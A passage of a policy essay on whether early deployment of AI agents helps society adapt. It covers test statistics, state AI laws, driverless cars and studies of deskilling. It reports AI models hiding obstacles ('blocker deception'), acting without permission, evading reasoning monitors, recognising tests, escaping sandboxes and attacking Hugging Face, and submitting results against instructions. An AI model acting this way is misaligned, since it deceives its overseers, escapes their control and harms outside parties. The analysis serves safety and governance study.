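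*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that in late September, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI confirmed it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become less honest about what it had and had not done, and more prone to going ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools where this might be unsafe.

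OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope, but the next version lost that improvement. Staff caught the problem in testing before release. Developers apparently cannot assume that a model inherits good behaviour from its predecessor, so they have to test each new model for it.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reversed most of the decline. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, it was more likely to not mention that something, such as a missing file, had kept it from doing the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, reduce it substantially, but only where those instructions are present.

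Failures may also be getting harder to notice. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results in which GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of knowing it was in a test and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

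### Do other developers learn the lesson?

Other companies have had similar failures, so they could use what OpenAI learned. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also seen agents escape their sandboxes in internal tests. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It is less clear whether any of these companies avoided a failure because another had reported one.

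OpenAI and Anthropic also drew different conclusions about whether to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work on models in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Anthropic announced a delay of its own more than three months later. The companies may have faced different risks, but both were preparing to go public, which gave each a reason to interpret the evidence in its own favour.

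According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Commercial secrecy limits what such investigations can share. OpenAI redacted some of METR's description of how the company had trained and used the research model, and another developer would need that information to judge whether its own training might produce the same behaviour. METR also acknowledged that a critical report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders, but it stands by its conclusions.

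Discoveries that improve performance seem to spread more easily. OpenAI's long-running model submitted its benchmark result to GitHub against instructions. The company quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it to set several records. One record entry came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited OpenAI's model.

### What 3,000 clean runs can prove

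Even a perfect record provides limited evidence. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. (A convenient approximation for any clean record is three divided by the number of runs.)

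A failure rate of 0.1% may be acceptable for an agent that books restaurants, but at a million runs a day, it would mean 1,000 failures daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

The runs also have to be independent. If the 3,000 runs were 30 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the agent always behaved the same way on a given task, they would provide only as much evidence as 100 runs, and the bound would rise to about 3%. Agents that influence one another are a more serious problem. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were acting together, so testing each one alone could have been very misleading about what they would do as a group.

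The bound applies only to the mix of tasks tested. Suppose the agent misbehaves only when its task is impossible, and 30 of the 3,000 tasks were impossible. Thirty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9.5% on such tasks. In a test like ExploitGym, where about 22% of the tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, the overall failure rate could then be about 2%, or 20 times the original bound. OpenAI similarly cautions in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

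The bound also doesn't carry over to a new model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance the next model differs in a way that makes the old record irrelevant, and that in this case it fails in 10% of runs. Its expected failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the 0.1% bound, and further tests of the old model cannot reduce it. A longer record with weak agents eventually stops adding much, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the next model is similar enough.

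### Failures that nobody can learn from

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that trial and error is a poor guide to the worst outcomes. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. If that works for AI, he expects people to survive anyway. He therefore expects disasters mainly in situations where it doesn't work, and thinks safety research should focus on those.

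Trial and error might fail because AI improves too suddenly for people to respond, or because a model hides its aims. Wentworth also gave less dramatic reasons. People may not know what to look for. In his example, someone asks an AI to design a simple fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether the design would also make it easy to build a bomb. Training can also hide problems, because a model rewarded for work that looks good may learn to make its faults less visible.

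This argument is about where to direct effort, not how likely those situations are. But it does weaken an inference that supporters of early deployment sometimes draw from the number of failures already fixed. OpenAI found and fixed many of the failures of 2026, but the failures people find and fix are mostly ones that trial and error can handle. A long list of them is little evidence of how many failures it can't handle.

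Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give a sharper version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that researchers can study a failure and try again until an AI is able to overpower people, after which a serious enough failure would leave nobody to try again. Methods based on experience from before that point would therefore have to work on the first attempt after it. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch. Some probes have been lost to faults that the ground tests missed.

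An AI too weak to win a conflict with people might cooperate whatever its aims were, so its cooperation would reveal little about what it would do once it could win. The long-running model is a mild precedent, since OpenAI's models became more likely to leave the sandbox as they got better at finding a way out. But people noticed this behaviour and corrected it. Whether an AI can overpower people also depends on its permissions, the defences around it and whether it can work with other AIs, so there may be many intermediate stages at which a failure is serious but survivable. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that there will still be a first stage at which people cannot recover, however many stages come before it.

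OpenAI accepts part of this. It called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for new training methods as well as new models, and it warned against assuming that current training produces aligned AI by default. This matters because training methods have changed often. OpenAI had trained the research model behind the July attack to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and both qualities contributed to the attack. Experience with less persistent agents that worked alone would have been a poor basis for predicting the attack.

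### Failures that leave traces

The main reply is that dangerous behaviour rarely appears without earlier signs, and the July attack supports this. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become steadily more common. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, had risen sharply. The agents had also described their actions plainly, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. The company could have seen the problem coming if it had been checking for these signs.

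OpenAI did this analysis after the attack, though, using monitors it had improved with hindsight. Anyone who had tracked only the total amount of unauthorised communication would have seen nothing unusual. The reply also assumes that a bad tendency appears before the model can do serious damage, and that people can still recognise the signs. Both were true in July, but they may not be true of a model that can tell when people are testing it and has a reason to wait. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that developers should not count on recognising the signs so easily in future. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that people can learn from cheating that grows gradually, but they provide little evidence about models that conceal their aims.

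A finding that a particular model stays in its sandbox may be out of date as soon as the next model arrives, but some lessons depend less on the model. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule would have been useful on 27 June, and it would probably be useful with a much stronger agent too, as long as the monitor still works on that agent.

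## Do institutions adapt because they are exposed to agents?

OpenAI's rule about pausing after severe alerts affects only one company. For early deployment to make society safer, banks, courts, legislatures and software maintainers also have to change what they do. The record since 2023 suggests that exposure to agents reveals problems quickly, but that fixing them depends on whether somebody has the staff, money and legal power to act. Supporters of early deployment usually assume that exposure will bring about the necessary changes.

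### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Retraining a model or restricting who can use it therefore doesn't count. The paper describes harm as a chain in which developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Society can adapt at each of the last three links, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the first harm or remedying the damage.

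In one of the paper's examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff in order to steal secrets. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private. It can make the attack more likely to fail by training staff to spot such emails and giving very few people access to the secrets. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones make the stolen files less useful. The same three kinds of measure apply to an agent that pays invoices. Penalties for forgery deter fraud, the bank can prevent a loss by holding the payment until a person confirms it, and insurance covers losses that still occur.

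Adapting means repeatedly assessing the risks, choosing measures, putting them into practice and checking whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to do this its resilience. Exposure helps most with assessing risks, because people see where things go wrong when they use agents, and it also helps them check whether a measure works. It doesn't provide the money for a measure or persuade anyone to adopt it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that it took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Known measures can go unused because the people who would have to act don't share an understanding of the problem, because institutions lack the skills or money, or because countries fail to coordinate.

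Deployment can also increase how much society has to adapt. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri et al., 2026) argues that a company makes society more vulnerable as its agents reach more people and systems. Offsetting this takes separate work, such as giving customers tools to spot failures or publishing reports that others can learn from. But much of the benefit goes to other people, so each organisation tends to do too little of it.

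The delay between a new capability and the measures that deal with it is the *adaptation lag*. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) thought this lag was arguably a problem already and would get much worse if AI progress accelerated. It includes the time it takes to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. Suppose these take six, 12 and 12 months, for a total of 30. If exposure to agents cuts the time spent noticing to one month, the total falls to 25. But this gain would disappear if early deployment also slightly shortened the doubling time of agents' time horizons, from 3.6 months to three, because the horizons would still double just over eight times during the lag.

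### What has prompted governments to act?

If exposure starts the cycle, government action should tend to follow public experience with AI. The table lists some of the main government responses in Europe and the United States since 2023 and what seems to have prompted each. Several had more than one cause, so the last column is partly a matter of judgment.

| Date | Response | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|
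| March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT | A product, including a leak of users' data |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adds rules for general-purpose models to the draft AI Act | A product |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers to report very large training runs and safety test results | Products and forecasts |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts an international summit on AI safety and sets up a testing institute | Forecasts |
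| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, a law on AI safety and transparency | Forecasts |
| March 2026 | New York completes its RAISE Act | Forecasts |
| June–October 2026 | Florida and then eight other states sue OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users | A product in public use |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts a similar law to California's and New York's | Forecasts and the other states' laws |
| August 2026 | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI, and Alabama issues a subpoena | An incident |
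| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI over its agents | The same incident |

The clearest case of public exposure leading to action is the lawsuits over ChatGPT, which came more than three years after it launched. They concern chatbots that allegedly gave dangerous advice or encouraged delusions. None of the responses in the table arose mainly from customers' experience with agents.

The state laws came mostly from forecasts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" behind SB 53. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people unprotected. The law makes developers disclose how they manage risk so that later rules can rest on better evidence. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) said that a state department would recommend updates every year. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation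 bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Dougherty (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed the state's law partly because Congress and the president had not passed one. Most of this is the first step in Bernardi's cycle, because these governments were setting up ways to find out about harm and had hardly begun to choose defences against it.

Governments can also undo their preparations. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, when agents were just becoming useful.

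Institutions responded much faster to the break-in at Hugging Face, the incident behind the last two rows, than they had to forecasts or products. Within weeks, a coalition led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests until it could show they were under control. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, 34 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. California sued less than four months after the disclosure.

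This case is good evidence that a visible failure prompts institutions to act, but weak evidence for deploying agents early, because these agents were in an internal test. The public learned of the attack because it had an outside victim. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself.

### A reporting law that missed the incident

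SB 53 was meant to ensure that California learned of dangerous failures of this sort. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A deputy director of that office told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The duty covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, along with some dangerously deceptive behaviour by models, but it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

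San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reported in 2025 that legislators had weakened a provision on hacking so that it applied only where physical harm occurred. They had also cut the maximum fine for the worst events from $10 million to $1 million. So California had foreseen the general problem and passed a law in time, but the law was too narrow to cover the first serious case.

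The public may not hear of an incident even when a developer reports it. CalMatters (2025) reported that people cannot get the reports through public records requests, and that companies can have trade secrets removed from the versions that legislators and the governor see. The state will publish its first summary of incidents in 2027. Clymer and colleagues had pointed out that governments had no way to track models used only inside a company, and one provision of the law addresses this gap. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

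The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce this until a year later. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report, a much shorter deadline than California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. So developers had no duty under it to report anything that happened in the summer of 2026.

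California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on much older and broader laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in tests more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company has identified.

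No court has ruled on these claims. Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, which may not add up to much for OpenAI, depending on how a court counts violations. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he also wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from them. Those orders would matter more. The episode suggests that general laws can help institutions adapt, because officials can use them against a failure that nobody described in advance.

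A stricter law might have helped sooner. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, thinks it would have covered the July attack. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Both claims are guesses, and a yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that developed between May and July. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

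The incident changed some positions. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but the month after the attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At a hearing in late October, California legislators promised a package of bills for the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

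Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, wording that fits the July attack well. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the current rate, agents' time horizons would double five times in that period, so the best agents might then have time horizons 32 times as long as when the bill passed.

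### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Software security allows a more direct comparison between what people learn and what they repair. AI has become very good at finding software flaws, and each discovery gives people precise information they can act on.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, from about 700 to 1,400.

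Repair has kept up in some places. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft has its own engineers and can send updates directly to customers, while many other widely used programs depend on a few volunteers.

Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI shows a much larger backlog. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, because maintainers can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger, and some reports were probably recent. VulnCheck also sells information about software flaws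 and was writing as a critic. But only a very large undercount of fixes would change the conclusion that most of the flaws remained unfixed.

Once maintainers receive more reports than they can fix, finding more flaws doesn't improve safety unless they also get better at choosing which to fix first. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that they receive 600 reports a month and can fix 200. The backlog grows by 400 a month and reaches 4,800 after a year. Even if they doubled their repairs, it would reach 2,400.

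Knowledge of unrepaired flaws also carries some risk. A list of several thousand known flaws is valuable to a thief, and publishing a repair can show attackers how to break into systems whose owners have not installed it. It is still generally better to know, because the flaws exist either way and attackers with similar models could find them too. AI could eventually help by writing and testing repairs. So far in software security, exposure has produced knowledge quickly, but the institutions that had to act on it have been too small.

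### What happened with driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest we have to a real test of the early-deployment argument, because companies put cars with limited autonomy on public roads in stages while regulators watched.

California began preparing to regulate self-driving cars when there were few to regulate. A 2012 law required its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules, and companies now need separate permits to test cars with a safety driver, to test them without one and to offer them to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether companies can charge passengers. Companies must report collisions to the DMV, and since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has also required crash reports.

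In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of another Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it while trying to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but nobody had prepared the software for exceptions like this.

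The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and expanded to other cities. Its own researchers have reported that its cars had far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had.

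Waymo's cars also continued to show faults in use. Some were only a nuisance. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of cars that honked at one another at night in a San Francisco parking lot. In 2025 a school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, even after a software change intended to prevent it. Waymo issued a recall in December.

On the whole, this supports the early-deployment argument. Limited use exposed failures that tests had missed, and officials could restrict one company without stopping another that had a better record. But regulators also learned how much they relied on the company's honesty. Crash reports were most useful when officials could compare them with other evidence, such as video, and could suspend a permit without waiting for a court.

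Few of these conditions hold for AI agents. A developer in the United States needs no permit to release one or to test its hacking skills. An agent's failure may appear only in company records, whereas a car crash happens on a public street. An update to an agent can also reach millions of users on the same day, while a robotaxi company has to build each car. Institutions were slow to adapt even to driverless cars. Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in 2022, but California police could not issue a company a formal notice for its driverless car's traffic violation until July 2026.

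### Does slow diffusion leave enough time?

Four years might be quick enough if powerful AI spreads slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that its economic and social effects will take decades. Second Thoughts sets out their reasoning in four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits change in response. The early stages need feedback from the later ones, so progress cannot get far ahead of use.

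Their evidence is largely about the difference between how AI performs in tests and how it performs and is used in practice. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A study from August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it was used in 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. More recent figures are higher, but they still show that most employees do not use AI every day.

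If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions have time to adapt, but only partly because of early deployment. In their account, safety concerns, regulation and ordinary inertia slow adoption until a product has a record of reliability. Hurrying deployment to speed up learning would weaken the caution that gives institutions this time.

Second Thoughts raises several possible replies. Developers can train some skills, such as programming, without waiting for feedback from real-world use. AI might adapt to existing jobs, so firms would not have to reorganise around it. Companies that ignore the usual caution could take business from more cautious ones. This is roughly what has happened in programming. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) acknowledged that software engineers and AI researchers had been the first to need to adapt. He still thinks the framework is correct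 "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself.

The July attack points to a different limitation. Slow diffusion protects people from harms that grow with use, such as lost jobs or bad medical decisions, but not from an agent that attacks outsiders from inside a laboratory, because such an attack doesn't require anyone to adopt the agent first.

### False reassurance and failures that seem normal

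Officials can also draw the wrong lesson from exposure to weak agents. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the next generation of agents will be dangerous, and weak agents then go three years without causing a disaster. Because these agents are too weak to cause one, three quiet years were likely either way, say 95% if their successors are safe and 90% if they are dangerous. By Bayes's rule, the officials should still put the chance of danger at about 19%. If they wrongly assume that three quiet years had only a 30% chance if the successors are dangerous, they will put it at about 7% and prepare much less.

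Something like this may have happened in 2024. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", because the models it was meant for were not yet known to exist. It was true that no such models were known, but that was little evidence of what models would be like in 2026. Laws can also give people false reassurance. Newsom said in his veto message that SB 1047 might give the public "a false sense of security", and the law he signed a year later might have led people to expect that the state would hear about an attack like the one in July.

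People may also see failures and get used to them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke up after launch in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' seals that the design did not allow for. The shuttles came back safely each time, so the engineers gradually came to accept some damage. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the agents' unauthorised activity. This may be a small example of the same thing, although poor communication could also explain it. When every major developer reports the same kind of failure, it can begin to seem normal.

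Clumsy agents could instead make people more wary, as the public reaction to the July attack suggests. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local, and legislators who had settled for a weak law began to write stronger ones. But these people were reacting to a sudden, dramatic failure that they could not easily dismiss as routine.

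This is a problem for the argument for small steps, because gradual deployment is meant to keep each failure small, and people are most likely to get used to small failures. Developers and regulators can partly avoid this by deciding in advance which failures will stop a deployment. California's permits gave the DMV the power to stop Cruise's deployment, but SB 53 gives no official a similar power over an AI agent.

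## Does early use create dependence that is hard to reverse?

Being able to stop an agent is of little use if people can no longer manage without the agent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, so much relies on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol. Car makers had designed engines for leaded fuel, so removing the lead meant changing the engines too.

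Early deployment helps with the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because people find out about harms sooner. It may make the second half worse, because use also makes a technology hard to remove. The outcome depends on whether harms show before people become dependent. If a harm takes two years to show and dependence takes five, people have three years to act before the technology becomes hard to remove. If dependence takes one year, the technology is already hard to remove when the harm shows.

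### How people come to rely on agents

An accountant who leaves the monthly accounts to an agent gets slower at doing them herself. Her firm may start promising clients their accounts within an hour, which no person could manage. If agents do the work that trainees used to do, the firm may stop hiring trainees, and in ten years it will have no experienced accountants to promote. By then its investors, its clients and the agents' developers will have reasons to oppose restrictions on agents.

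People can rely on agents to different degrees. Some may find working without one slow and unpleasant but still be able to do it. Others may have lost the skill, or never learned it, and need time to train. An organisation is dependent in the strict sense only if it can't keep operating while its people train. Most of the evidence is about the first two cases.

Whether an organization is actually unable to withdraw its agents also depends on what other organizations are doing. Suppose agents let a bank cut a department from 100 people to 40, and the bank can recruit and train five people a month. It would need a year to replace the agents. It could replace them faster by hiring from other banks, but not if those banks were withdrawing the same agents at the same time.

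### Programmers who would not work without AI

The best-known evidence of reliance comes from an experiment that partly failed because some programmers did not want to work without AI. In August 2025, METR (2026) began its second study of how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. The 57 participants submitted more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other programmers refused to take part for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

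This made the measurement unreliable. METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for participants from its first study and by 4% for new ones, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR thinks AI probably saved more time than this, because the tasks where it would have helped most were missing.

METR thinks the refusals were partly due to a pay cut, from $150 an hour in the first study to $50. This makes them weaker evidence of dependence, since someone who would work without AI for $150 but not for $50 can still do the work. The participants typically had ten years' experience, and they finished many tasks without AI.

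Inconvenience can still turn into dependence. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. An employer who sets deadlines and staff numbers on the assumption that such tasks take two hours will find it very hard to return to working without AI, even if every programmer remembers how.

### Do people lose skills or fail to learn them?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The difference given in the paper is 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage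 points. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

Quiz scores seem to have depended on how people used the chatbot. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took about two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so more motivated people may have chosen to ask about concepts. In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of people told to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did, although they may have just wanted to finish sooner.

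A similar gap appeared among 55 programming students in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026). Students with AI scored 89% on a coding task, compared with 69% for those without it. On a quiz straight afterwards, the students with AI scored 41% and the others scored 53%. Two days later, the quiz scores were 39% and 52%. The students with AI had learned less from the task, but they did not forget faster.

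Even a few minutes of AI help can make people do worse once it is removed. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people practise fractions, some of them with AI, and then removed the AI without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, people who had practised with AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Within the AI group, those who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who said they had asked for hints. Participants are unlikely to have forgotten fractions in 15 minutes, so they had probably missed some practice or become less willing to try, and their pay did not depend on getting the answers right.

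Results from longer courses are more reassuring. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies of 1,069 people who were learning to program. When the exam allowed AI, students who had learned with it scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who had learned without it, a large difference. When the exam did not allow AI, the two groups did about equally well. The estimated difference was −0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.24, so a moderate loss or gain remains possible. Students usually know that an exam is coming, which gives them an incentive to learn, and employees often lack that incentive.

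These skills matter for controlling agents. Anthropic found that when Claude Code sessions ran into trouble, 4% of those with users who seemed to be novices in the subject reached verifiable success, such as passing tests, compared with 15% for users who seemed to be experts. Across all sessions, most of the benefit of expertise came from reaching an intermediate level, and people from other professions did almost as well as software engineers. So people may be able to lose some coding skill without losing control of agents, as long as they understand what the code is for.

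### What happened to the doctors?

Evidence that experienced people lose skills they already had comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. Doctors working without AI found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer growths, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Other changes at the clinics during those months may still have contributed to it.

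Later studies did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found growths of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it. The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose while they had AI, and afterwards was not significantly different from their starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

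A study at a Japanese hospital provides some evidence against even a temporary loss of skill. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied 4,712 matched patients over three years while half of the examination rooms had AI. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve naturally over such a long period, which could hide a loss.

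The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss either. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI also did not help these doctors find more growths, so they had little reason to rely on it.

Across these studies, the evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them is stronger than the evidence that experts quickly lose what they know. But the AI in the colonoscopy studies only marked a screen while a doctor did everything else. An agent that takes over a whole job leaves people with much less practice, and the effect of a few months of exposure would be weak evidence of the effect of ten years.

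### When people have had to do without

People have paused AI systems and carried on without them, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. San Francisco managed without Cruise's driverless cars because it still had taxis, buses and Waymo.

Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 was a larger test. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half for the first two working days and then recovered. More Italians also began using tools that get around internet blocks, so some of the recovery may have come from people who were still using ChatGPT. The service was only four months old, and few firms could have rebuilt their work around it by then.

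Use may also teach people to supervise agents. Experienced Claude Code users, for instance, interrupt the agent more often than beginners do. But someone who is good at interrupting an agent can still be unable to do its work for a month. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that very reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones, because users become complacent and stop noticing errors. If so, people may become less able to step in as agents improve.

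### A threshold in the capacity to adapt

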